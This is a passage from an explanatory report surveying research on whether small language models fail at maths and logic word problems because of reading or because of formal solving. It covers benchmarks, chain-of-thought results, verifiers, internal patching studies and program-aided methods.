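# Can small language models solve formal maths and logic problems once they understand the wording?

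## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training, and a model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. The largest models have hundreds of billions or more. There is no agreed upper limit for a "small" model. *Effective Learning for Small Reasoning Models* (2025) puts small reasoning models at roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Understanding from Reasoning via Problem Space Mapping for Small-scale Model Reasoning*, set the limit at 1.5 billion, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, set it at 3 billion. In this report, a small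 language model is one with up to about four billion parameters.

To solve a maths or logic problem written in ordinary language, a small language model must both understand the words and solve the formal problem they describe. One explanation of small models' failures is that they use up their limited capacity on the language, because the same problem can be phrased in countless ways and padded with irrelevant details. On this view, a small model can solve the formal problem once it has understood the wording. Wang and colleagues hold something close to this, calling the complexity and variability of natural language "a key obstacle" for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving >97% on GSM8K*, sorted the wrong answers that GPT-3.5, a much larger model, gave to school word problems, and similarly identified misunderstanding of the question as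 the main limit.

The claim combines two ideas. The first, the size reading, is that a model needs few parameters to solve formal problems. Xu and colleagues give the fullest statement of this idea. They conjecture that reasoning with checkable results (searching, respecting constraints, correcting errors, combining steps) compresses into a compact, reusable core, whereas general knowledge takes up room because there are so many separate facts to cover. The second, the comprehension reading, is that a model that understands a problem will nearly always solve it correctly.

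Either could be true without the other. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describe a one-billion-parameter model that scores 94% on the 2026 paper of AIME, a hard American school competition, which supports the size reading. But they trained it on mathematics from the start, so its skill was not a by-product of training on general text. They also warn that outside mathematics it may misinterpret a request, or replace it with a maths problem that looks vaguely similar, so the model is better at solving problems than at understanding requests.

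### Two problems worked through

*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses this word problem (a maths problem told as a short story): Weng earns $12 an hour babysitting and works for 50 minutes. How much does she earn?

Formulation means turning the wording into the expression it describes. Pay is rate times time, but the rate is per hour and the time is in minutes, so the 50 minutes become 50/60 of an hour and the expression is 12 × 50/60. The story is no longer needed, and no arithmetic has been done yet. Calculation means working out the expression's value. Here, 50/60 is 5/6, and 12 × 5/6 = 10, so she earns $10.

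A model that overlooks the units writes 12 × 50 and gets 600, which is correct arithmetic on the wrong expression. Another model might write the right expression, 12 × 50/60, but make a mistake in the division and answer 100. A marker who sees only the final number can't tell whether the model set up the problem wrongly or miscalculated. Cheng and colleagues therefore test the two skills separately. To test whether a model can turn the wording into an expression, they replace the numbers with letters, so the right response is x × y/60 and the model has nothing to calculate. To test its arithmetic, they give it the expression without the word problem.

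Logic problems split in the same way, into translation and deduction, where deduction means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Take three sentences about the tiles in a shed: every glazed tile is cracked; no cracked tile is for sale; therefore no glazed tile is for sale. First-order logic is a formal language with predicates, connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". With ∀ for "for all", → for "if ... then" and ¬ for "not", the translation is:

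- ∀x (Glazed(x) → Cracked(x))
- ∀x (Cracked(x) → ¬ForSale(x))
- to prove: ∀x (Glazed(x) → ¬ForSale(x))

The deduction starts with any glazed tile. By the first line it is cracked, and by the second it is not for sale. Since this applies to any glazed tile, no glazed tile is for sale. A solver is a conventional program, such as Z3 or Prover9, that settles formal problems by fixed rules. It can do this half without a language model.

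A solver cannot repair a bad translation, though. Suppose a model reverses the first sentence and writes ∀x (Cracked(x) → Glazed(x)). The conclusion no longer follows, because an uncracked glazed tile might be for sale. The solver would report this correctly, but its answer would be wrong for the original problem.

### What a final score leaves out

Suppose that a right answer needs both a right formulation and a right calculation, and that errors in one are independent of errors in the other. Then

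P(right answer) = P(right formulation) × P(right calculation).

Suppose, using invented figures, that one model formulates problems correctly with probability 0.8 and calculates correctly with probability 0.25, while a second model has these probabilities reversed. Both score 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. With perfect reading, the first would score only 0.25, while the second would score 0.8. Reading is therefore the main obstacle for the second model but not for the first, even though their original scores are identical.

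Real errors are not independent, and a more general identity does without the assumption. Write F for a right formulation and R for a right answer:

P(R) = P(F) × P(R | F) + P(not F) × P(R | not F).

The comprehension reading is the claim that P(R | F), the chance of a right answer given a right formulation, is close to 1. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated this probability in *From Abstract to Contextual*. They rewrote competition problems as stories about subjects such as drones and energy systems, and in one version hid some of the conditions inside small sub-problems. They asked each model to solve the stories and, in a separate prompt, to state only the mathematical problem inside them. Another model judged whether that statement matched the original.

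| Model | Right formulation, P(F) | Right answer given right formulation, P(R given F) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 (far larger) | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The two middle rows matter most here. The models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters formulate problems equally well, but the larger one is far more likely to go on to solve them, so reading ability hardly explains the difference. The figures are rough, since a model might formulate a story correctly under one prompt and misread it under the other, which would lower the figures in the right-hand column. However, it is not obvious why this would lower the 1.7-billion model's figure so much more than the 4-billion model's.

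The comprehension reading fits the results better when the mathematics is easier. For the smallest model, P(R | F) is 52.2% on stories made from MATH, a broad collection of competition problems, and 1.7% on stories made from the 2025 AIME.

In the same data, formulating a problem correctly and solving it correctly are linked. For Qwen3-4B, 79.2% of right answers came with a right formulation, compared with 61.6% of all answers. The two percentages would be about equal if formulating and solving were independent. Problems with harder mathematics are also harder to formulate, so the two kinds of failure tend to occur on the same problems.

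Cao and colleagues trace roughly 80% of the failures of three models, all larger than four billion parameters, to formulation. But they counted only stories whose plain version the same model had already solved, which excludes most cases where solving was the trouble. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different mix of errors in wrong solutions, with 185 of understanding, 135 of arithmetic or algebra, 32 of mathematical knowledge and 230 of logic. Some problems are counted more than once. Of the 185 errors of understanding, 69 were misread figures, tables or graphs, which a plain word problem does not contain.

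Another way to test the claim is to make the problems easier to understand. Wang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to rewrite problems in a standard form, then trained smaller models to treat the original wording as they treated the rewritten version. Average accuracy over six tests was higher than with the best rival training method, by 2.06 points for a model with half a billion parameters and by 2.35 points for one with a billion. Zhong and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to extract the core question and the relevant facts before solving, and its score on school word problems rose from 78.9% to 82.3%. These gains are small for methods that target the supposed main obstacle. However, neither method guarantees that the model reads the problem correctly, so the effect of a correct reading could be larger.

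### The tests

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems written by people, each needing two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. The paper attributes the problems' difficulty to both interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps, so a GSM8K score alone cannot separate the two. SVAMP consists of word problems that need a single operation, some of which include an irrelevant number. MATH contains competition problems in seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and many studies use a 500-problem selection from it, MATH-500. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 30 problems a year across two papers. Its answers are whole numbers from 000 to 999 (*When2Think*, 2026), so a program can mark them instantly and a blind guess is almost always wrong.

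For logic, ProofWriter gives a model computer-generated facts and rules in simple English, and the model must decide whether a given statement follows from them. FOLIO sets the same task with premises and conclusions written by people in more natural language, and pairs each sentence with its translation into first-order logic. The last test, miniF2F, consists of mathematical statements up to olympiad level, already written in formal languages such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step of a proof. Because the model has no story to interpret, miniF2F comes closest to measuring formal solving alone.

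### How models learn to solve problems, and how researchers score them

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a few worked examples in the prompt could get very large models to write these steps. The steps become part of the text that the model is continuing, so it can work through a long problem as a series of shorter ones. Cobbe and colleagues found that a six-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems when they trained it to write the solution first, and 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly.

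Two kinds of training are common in work on small models. Distillation trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs, usually its written solutions, or on the probabilities the stronger model gives to each possible next token. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers needs no solutions to copy. The model tries a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. This works only on problems the model already solves sometimes, because if every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce. Xu and colleagues therefore drop problems that their model never solves, along with those it always solves.

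Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, the same problem can come out right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt is correct; researchers often estimate it by averaging many, and Xu and colleagues average 64 for most of their maths tests. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

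pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1, pass@10 is about 0.65. The model is still far from solving the problem reliably, because someone has to identify the correct attempt. But a high pass@k does show that the model can produce the solution, which helps determine whether training added an ability or only made an existing one more reliable.

### Three senses of "acquiring reasoning"

In the weakest sense, a model has learned to reason if it answers new problems correctly. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes memorization, which replays patterns from the training data, from reasoning, which applies general rules to a problem that never appeared in that data. In practice, it is hard to know which problems appeared. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, can make recall look like reasoning. New competition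 papers are useful for this reason, although a new problem may still closely resemble an old one.

A stricter sense of "solve" requires valid steps as well as a correct answer. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the correct number through flawed reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led a model of 137 billion parameters to correct answers, and found that 48 were sound and two had reached the answer by luck. That ratio is reassuring, but it comes from one large model on school arithmetic. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer doesn't directly keep the ratio high, because a lucky chain gets the same reward as a sound one. In Lean, a lucky answer doesn't count, because the proof has to pass the checker.

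The third sense is success that holds up when the wording or length of a problem changes. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) sets out the logic for wording. A paraphrase should not change a reasoning model's answer, but a small edit that alters the meaning should. A model that is reciting memorised answers will tend to do the opposite. Length is harder to interpret because errors compound. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, will complete a 20-step problem only about 36% of the time (0.95^20), even if it applies the right method throughout. A drop on longer problems is therefore evidence against reasoning only if it is steeper than compounding would produce.

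## Why earlier language models read well and reasoned badly

### From sentence patterns to neural networks

In 1964 computers could already solve equations, and the hard part of a word problem was reading it. *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System* (Bobrow, 1964) described STUDENT, a program that accepted algebra word problems written in a restricted form of English. In one problem, Tom runs 45 advertisements, and the number of customers he gets is twice the square of 20 per cent of the number of advertisements.

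STUDENT processed the wording in fixed stages. It replaced some words with standard forms, so that "twice" became "2 times", and tagged words such as "times", "square" and "percent" as operators. It split long sentences into short ones at set patterns, such as a comma followed by "and". A short sentence of the form "P1 is P2" became an equation between P1 and P2. The program broke up the two sides in an order set by the operators' ranks, and any remaining words became the name of an unknown. For Tom's customers, the result is 2 × (0.2 × 45)² = 162.

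STUDENT needed no information about what a customer is. It treated each phrase as a label, and a slightly different phrase as a different unknown, unless it could not find a solution and tried treating the two as the same. Its patterns could easily misread a sentence. In Bobrow's example, STUDENT took "the number of times I went to the movies" for a multiplication because of the word "times". Solving the equations was more dependable because a conventional routine did it, but the routine could not handle quadratic equations or work out how long two taps take to fill a tub together. In the notation used earlier, P(R | F) was high for the equations that the routine covered, and most of the difficulty was in P(F).

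From about 2017, researchers replaced the handwritten patterns with neural networks trained on pairs of problems and equations. In each network, an encoder turned the words into lists of numbers, and a decoder wrote an expression such as 8 − 3. Later designs wrote the expression as a tree. Cobbe and colleagues note in their review of this work that the strongest of these often used an encoder already trained on large amounts of general text. An ordinary program still worked out the value of the expression, so the networks only had to formulate the problem, and their scores don't measure how well they could calculate.

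### Right answers without the question

By 2020, scores on elementary word problems were high enough that many researchers considered them solved. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, tested whether the networks were using the information needed to solve the problems. They trained three networks in the usual way on two standard collections of elementary problems, MAWPS and ASDiv-A, then deleted the final question from every test problem. The remaining text might state that Jack gave Mary some pens, for example, but not whether the problem asked about Jack's pens or Mary's.

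Patel and colleagues also built a network that had no information about word order. It received the average of the representations of all the words, and could give some words more weight than others. The table compares its accuracy with that of Graph2Tree, the best of the three ordinary networks. The last column is for SVAMP, the new test they wrote afterwards.

| | MAWPS | ASDiv-A | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
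| Graph2Tree, full problem | 88.7% | 82.2% | 43.8% |
| Graph2Tree, question removed | 77.7% | 64.4% | 30.8% |
| Network without word order, full problem | 77.9% | 51.2% | 18.3% |
| Always the most common type of equation | 17.7% | 21.2% | 11.7% |

On MAWPS, deleting the question lowered Graph2Tree's score by only 11 points. This is partly a fault of the problems. If someone has 30 sweets and gives away 8, a person could also guess that the question is probably how many are left. Graph2Tree did make some use of the question, since with the question present it solved 63.3% of the ASDiv-A problems that it got wrong without it. The result for word order is harder to excuse, because word order distinguishes Jack giving pens to Mary from Mary giving pens to Jack.

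Patel and colleagues examined which words the network without word order relied on, and found that it usually put nearly all its weight on one. In a story about a postman who delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses, that word was "every", and the network correctly wrote 3 × 8. They then changed the story to give a total of 24 letters and ask for the number of houses. The network still relied on "every" and wrote 3 × 24. The word is a surface cue: it often accompanies multiplication in the training problems, so a network can score well by linking the two without representing the situation. Patel and colleagues note that other networks need not work this way, but argue that because such a crude network can score well, a good score is weak evidence of understanding.

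The researchers designed SVAMP as a test on which such cues would fail. They picked 100 varied one-operation problems from ASDiv-A and rewrote each in several ways. Some rewrites changed the question but not the story. Others changed the story so that it needed a different calculation. A third group reordered the sentences or added an irrelevant number, which should not affect the answer. The researchers discarded problems that needed more than two operations, which left 1,000. A child who could solve the original problems should find these no harder.

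Graph2Tree, trained on MAWPS and ASDiv-A together, fell to 43.8% on SVAMP. The drop was concentrated in problems with extra numbers. It solved 78.3% of problems with two numbers in the text and 25.4% of those with three. Two numbers allow only six one-operation expressions (one sum, one product, two differences and two quotients), so a cue that suggests the operation narrows the choice to one or two. Three numbers allow 18, and the network also has to identify which numbers are relevant.

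Some of the drop came from unfamiliarity, since the older collections contain few problems of this kind. When Patel and colleagues added SVAMP problems to the training data and tested on rewrites of different originals, the best accuracy rose to about 65%, still well below the 82% to 89% on the older tests. Because a program did all the arithmetic, every one of these errors came from turning the problem into the wrong equation. The networks of 2021 had learned which words go with which equations rather than how to read the problems, and the two were hard to tell apart on the older tests.

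Language models soon did better on SVAMP. In 2022 PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 79.0% of its problems after seeing eight worked examples in its prompt. Researchers have since turned to other kinds of rewording to test stronger models.

### A small model with an answer checker

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built GSM8K, also in 2021, to avoid the same fault in older collections, where many problems shared a template. They paid contractors to write problems and full solutions in ordinary language. The writers could use, alter or ignore sample questions generated by GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. The team measured how similar the problems were to one another and warned writers who were reusing a pattern. Other contractors then re-solved each problem, and the team fixed or dropped any whose answers differed. In a final check, answers still differed for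 1.7% of the problems. The dataset has about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems.

The team fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on this set, meaning they continued training the existing models on the new solutions. They also gave the models a calculator, a program that filled in the result whenever a model wrote a sum in a set format. Even with this help, the version with six billion parameters, somewhat above the limit for a small model here, reached only the 20.6% mentioned earlier. Since the calculator removed many arithmetic slips, most failures must have come from choosing the wrong steps. Accuracy rose slowly with size. Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line on a logarithmic scale and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to reach 80%.

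They then tried a different use of the small model. The procedure was:

1. Fine-tune a model on the training problems, but only for two passes through the data. With more passes its solutions became too alike.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, to estimate from a problem and a solution how likely the solution is to be right.
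4. For each test problem, generate 100 solutions and submit the one that the verifier scores highest.

With this method, the six-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a single solution. But computation grows roughly in line with parameter count, so writing and checking 100 solutions with the smaller models takes about seven times as much computation as writing one with the larger model.

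The experiment does show that the small model was weak partly because it could not reliably produce steps that were within its range. A verifier can only choose among the solutions it is given, so the model must have been producing correct solutions to many problems that it usually got wrong. Its pass@100 was therefore far above its pass@1.

The verifier may not have checked the reasoning closely. A large model writing solutions with a small verifier beat a small model with a large verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues infer from this that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse signs of a good solution. Accuracy rose as more solutions were generated, up to about 400 per problem, then began to fall, probably because a larger pool was more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly.

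### Chain of thought and the size threshold

In January 2022 Wei and colleagues reported the result that did most to link reasoning ability to model size. They prompted existing models from several families with eight example problems, without further training. The examples gave only answers in one condition and included a chain of thought in the other. These are some of the GSM8K scores; the GPT-3 sizes are presumed.

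| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Models under ten billion parameters performed slightly worse when they wrote out the steps. Wei and colleagues describe the smaller models' chains of thought as "fluent but illogical", which is probably the closest source for the idea that such models could read but not reason. But fluency describes how the models write, and a model can write a grammatical paragraph about a word problem without understanding the problem.

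One of their tests requires very little reading comprehension. A coin starts heads up, one named person flips it or does not, then another does the same, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. The examples in the prompt show the whole method, which is to count the flips and check whether the number is odd. With chain of thought, LaMDA's two-billion-parameter version scored 55.3% and its eight-billion version 55.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The 137-billion version scored 99.6%. The wording is unlikely to explain the small models' low scores, since they could not carry out a short procedure that the prompt had just demonstrated.

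On school word problems, the models made errors in both reading and reasoning. Wei and colleagues sorted 50 wrong solutions by the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA according to the correction each needed. Four needed only an arithmetic correction, eight had a wrong number in an equation, and eleven lacked a single step. The other 27 needed substantial rewriting, and almost all of these involved some misunderstanding of the problem. Of 45 errors by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, they classed 20 as misunderstandings, 18 as missing steps and 7 as other kinds. The 540-billion-parameter version corrected a good share of each kind.

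Misunderstanding was the largest single cause of failure in these counts, which seems to support the comprehension explanation, but some of the errors filed under it may have had other causes. One involves 110 coins, with 30 more gold than silver. LaMDA subtracted 30 from 110 and concluded that 80 were silver. The correct method is to solve g + s = 110 and g − s = 30, which gives 70 gold coins and 40 silver. The model may have misread "30 more", or it may have understood the words but not known how to set up two equations. We cannot tell which from its written solution. Both models in this analysis also had far more than four billion parameters. Wei and colleagues report only in general terms that small models were weak at arithmetic, failed at simple tasks of substituting new names into a known pattern, and often repeated themselves or never reached an answer.

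A further experiment suggests that even the large models did not read and reason in cleanly separate stages. When the prompt asked the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA to write a single equation before its answer, it scored 5.4% on GSM8K, no better than when it answered directly. With a chain of thought in words, it scored 14.3%. On SVAMP, where most problems need one operation, the equation alone did nearly as well as the full chain. The model could translate a short problem into an equation in one step, but it needed to work through a longer one piece by piece, so the chain of thought helped it formulate the problem as well as solve it.

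### What the 100-billion figure left untested

Wei and colleagues reported that chain of thought began to help at around 100 billion parameters. Other work that year supported this figure. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected tasks on which models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. It also listed prompting and training methods that had no benefit below a certain size. By December, a survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), had reported that reasoning seemed to appear only in large models such as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. It concluded that using large models might be better than training small ones for particular tasks.

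This summary was reasonable, since several families of models showed the same pattern on arithmetic and on the coin task, but the threshold was less sharp than it suggested. PaLM with 62 billion parameters gained 20 points on GSM8K from chain of thought, while LaMDA, with more than twice as many parameters, gained 8. At eight billion parameters, PaLM scored 74.4% on the coin task and LaMDA 55.5%. Size alone doesn't explain these differences, and the two families were also trained differently. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* notes that models with more parameters had usually also been trained with more computation.

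The scoring may have exaggerated the jump as well. Researchers score GSM8K on the final answer alone, and a single wrong step usually makes that answer wrong. On problems with five independent steps, a model that gets each step right half the time will write a fully correct solution to 3% of them. At 70% per step the figure is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. Steady improvement in single steps would look like a sudden gain in ability. None of these studies measured accuracy per step across model sizes, so this is only a possible explanation.

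The larger limitation of the chain-of-thought experiments was that they tested prompting but not training. They gave each model, trained on general text, eight examples in the prompt, and showed that small models trained this way could not pick up step-by-step solving from them. There was already some evidence that a small model could learn it from training. The six-billion-parameter model that Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned on 7,500 written solutions scored 20.6% on GSM8K in 2021, while the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues prompted scored 2.4%. The fine-tuned model had a calculator, which accounts for some of the difference but surely not most of it, because adding a calculator to chain of thought gained the larger models only two to four points on this test. The fine-tuned model also outscored the prompted LaMDA with 137 billion parameters.

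Few people pursued this at the time because worked solutions were expensive. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that even their 175-billion-parameter model would need at least a hundred times more training data to reach 80%, which would have meant paying people to write about 750,000 solutions. Wei and colleagues gave the cost of such data as a reason to prompt models instead of training them, but they also noted that machine-generated examples might avoid this cost, and they suggested further research on reasoning in smaller models. The 100-billion figure therefore depended on worked solutions staying scarce and on models learning mathematics mostly from general text. Both conditions have since changed, and models with one to three billion parameters now solve competition problems much harder than anything in GSM8K.

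## Separating reading the problem from calculating the answer

Researchers disagree about whether formulating the problem or calculating the answer is the main obstacle. Cheng and colleagues found that models were worse at calculating than at formulating. By contrast, Wang and colleagues designed DURIT, the rewriting method mentioned earlier, on the premise that varied wording overloads small models.

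### Four versions of each problem

Cheng and colleagues gave models every problem in four versions. For the babysitting problem, these were:

| Version | What the model receives | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The story with its numbers | 10 |
| Calculation | 12 × (50/60) | 10 |
| Formulation with numbers | The story with its numbers | 12 × (50/60) |
| Formulation with letters | The story with x dollars and y minutes | x × (y/60) |

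The researchers used the GSM8K test problems and all of SVAMP. SVAMP already pairs each problem with an expression, so they only had to replace the numbers with letters. For GSM8K, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the version of each problem with letters and its expression. A program then put the original numbers back and checked the result against the known answer, and the researchers corrected the failures by hand.

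The study covered Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. The main prompt instructed the model to respond immediately, without writing any steps. Under this prompt, models across the size range were better at turning GSM8K word problems into expressions than at calculating the matching expressions. GPT-4o-mini graded the expressions that contained letters, and it agreed with the researchers on 94% of a sample of 120. In both disagreements shown in the paper, it had accepted a wrong expression, so the formulation scores may be slightly too high.

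The small models showed a different pattern on SVAMP, where each problem needs one operation. There the Llama models with one and three billion parameters did well at calculation, often better than at either kind of formulation. For these models, working out 5 − 3 is easier than finding "5 − 3" in a story, but working out an expression with several operations, without writing anything down, is harder than writing the expression.

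This is partly a result of how the test works. In the calculation test, the model has to produce the number 10 without writing any intermediate results. In the formulation test, it writes 12 × (50/60) token by token, and each token gives it another pass through its layers. The formulation test therefore allows more computation, and the difference matters most on problems with many operations. The weakness Cheng and colleagues measured on GSM8K is in mental arithmetic.

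They then let the models write a chain of thought before answering. The table shows the gain on GSM8K, in percentage points, for four models, each with more than four billion parameters.

| Version | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Calculation | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Formulation with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
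| Formulation with letters | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that chain of thought mainly helps models calculate. The averages support this, but the gains in the bottom row differ by model size. With letters, the two smaller models gained 11 to 13 points and the two larger ones gained about 1. If the trend continues below seven billion parameters, chain of thought may help small models formulate problems more than the average suggests.

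The models were better at formulating problems than at calculating answers, but they still made many formulation errors. Without written steps, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model correctly formulated only 45.7% of the GSM8K problems using letters instead of numbers, and the largest Qwen model 76.8%. Some of the Llama model's errors depended on the choice of letters. Its score fell to 42.8% with the same letters in reverse order and to 41.0% with random letters.

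However, 45.7% probably underestimates how often this model formulates problems correctly in ordinary use. Chain of thought raised its formulation score to 56.7%. It also raised its score on the original problems by 64.8 points, and therefore to at least 64.8%, so the model solved some problems that it could not turn into an expression with letters. It may have memorised some answers, since GSM8K is public, or solved problems in small steps without ever forming the whole expression. *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models* fits the second possibility. It fine-tuned a similar Llama model to write a series of short equations with no explanation, and that model reached 67.85% on GSM8K.

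### The order of work inside the model

Separate prompts can show that a model is able to formulate a problem and calculate the answer, but not whether it does one and then the other when it answers directly. To find out, Cheng and colleagues looked inside three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters while the models solved simple problems with one or two operations.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and the state after the last layer determines the next token. Patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another to find out what information it carries. The procedure was:

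1. Run the model on a problem whose solution is 5 + 3 = 8, and store the hidden state at every layer for the last token of the prompt.
2. Run it on another problem, whose solution is 11 − 7 = 4.
3. Repeat the run on 11 − 7, but at one layer replace the hidden state with the stored one from 5 + 3. Let the remaining layers continue as usual.
4. Record which answers become more or less probable, then try the next layer.

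In the Llama model with eight billion parameters, copying the state at layers 13 and 14 made 18 more probable. This is 11 + 7, the first problem's operation applied to the second problem's numbers, so the copied state carried the operation but not yet the first problem's numbers. From layer 15, the probability of 18 fell and that of 8 rose, so by then the state also carried 5 and 3. At layer 18, the model answered 8 almost with certainty, because the state already contained what it needed for the result.

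In a variation, the researchers took the hidden state from a problem about x − y and copied it into a run on 5 + 3. The model became more likely to answer 2 than 8. The copied state could not have supplied any numbers, so it must have supplied the subtraction. The method also worked for multiplication and division. It worked about as well when the two stories had unrelated wording, so at this stage the model represents the operation in a form that does not depend on the particular story. Both Qwen models represented the operator before calculating, but at different depths. In the smaller model, the operator appeared at layers 18 to 20 and calculation began at about layer 22. In the larger model, the operator appeared at layers 29 to 32 and calculation began at layer 36.

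This is good evidence that formulation and calculation are separate stages in these models, not just two ways of scoring them. But all three models are larger than this report's limit for a small model, and the problems were deliberately easy. On problems with two operations, the Llama model scored only 16.5%, so the researchers left it out of that part. The method also examines a single token, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that writes out a long solution.

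### Letting a computer do the arithmetic

If calculation is the weak part, a model can write a short program, such as `pay = 12 * 50 / 60`, and leave a conventional interpreter to run it. STUDENT and the networks of 2021 divided the work in much the same way, but a program can have many lines, with a name for each intermediate result. Two methods from 2022 and 2023, program-of-thought prompting and PAL (program-aided language models), used examples in the prompt to get language models to write such programs. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, 2025) gives a reason to prefer this approach. It found that much of the benefit of chain of thought comes from carrying out symbolic steps more accurately, and that a symbolic solver carries them out better still.

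*TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) showed how much training on programs could improve a small model. The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 with questions from the GSM8K training set and asked for new problems of the same kind, each with a Python program that solves it. About a third of the new problems contain irrelevant information. They removed problems that were very short or had no numbers, and programs that did not run. They could not check whether the remaining programs were correct, because the new problems had no known answers.

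The final set has 12.3 million problems and cost about $3,600 to generate, so the expense of worked solutions was no longer the barrier it had been in 2021.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on these programs. They also trained a verifier for three of the models, each the same size as its model, to choose among 48 candidate programs. The table shows their GSM8K scores.

| Parameters | One program | Best of 48, chosen by the verifier |
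|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 63.1% | 68.9% |
| 350 million | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 68.2% | 81.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 74.3% | not reported |

Before this training, the model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 44.6%. After it, and with the help of a verifier, the model did better than GPT-3.5, which scored 77.4% and had written the model's training data. This was possible because the verifier learned from a different source, the 7,473 GSM8K training problems with known answers.

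The scores in the first column reflect how well the models read the problems as well as how well they write programs. Python did the arithmetic, so nearly all the wrong answers must have come from programs that set the problem up wrongly or did not run. The smallest model wrote a program with the right answer for 63.1% of the problems, and making the model ten times larger added only 5.1 points. It seems that a model needs very few parameters to turn school word problems into working programs, given millions of examples. All of those examples derive from the GSM8K training questions, though, so the result covers only one type of problem. The models did transfer to SVAMP, where the 1.3-billion-parameter pair scored 75.6% without further training. A search for copied test questions found that 22 of 11 million questions shared a run of 13 words with a test problem, but such a search can't detect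 paraphrases.

Extra parameters helped more in the verifier, which chooses among candidate programs, than in the generator, which writes them. A 125-million-parameter generator with a 1.3-billion-parameter verifier scored 76.1%, while the reverse pairing scored 71.7%. Cobbe and colleagues had found the opposite with much larger models that wrote solutions in words. As in their experiments, the right solution was often among the candidates. An early version of the 1.3-billion-parameter model solved 94% of problems at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32).

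A model that writes a program still has to do any algebra itself. One TinyGSM problem says that Kim has 60 crayons, which is 4 times the number that is 8 less than the number of her markers, or 60 = 4(m − 8). Python cannot solve an equation in this form without a special library, so the model has to rearrange it and write 60 / 4 + 8, which Python evaluates to 23. Liu and colleagues found that models did worse with programs than with ordinary language on problems that require solving equations.

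*SwaFlow* (2026) fine-tunes models of up to a billion parameters on TinyGSM and runs the Python they write. It separately counts the programs that finish without an error.

### Programs and small models since 2025

Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, tested whether conventional software still helps when a very small model writes out its steps. In their main system, a large model first replaces the numbers in the problem with symbols. The small model then writes a solution that mixes explanation with equations in those symbols. A program extracts the equations, and SymPy, a conventional equation solver, puts the numbers back and calculates the answer.

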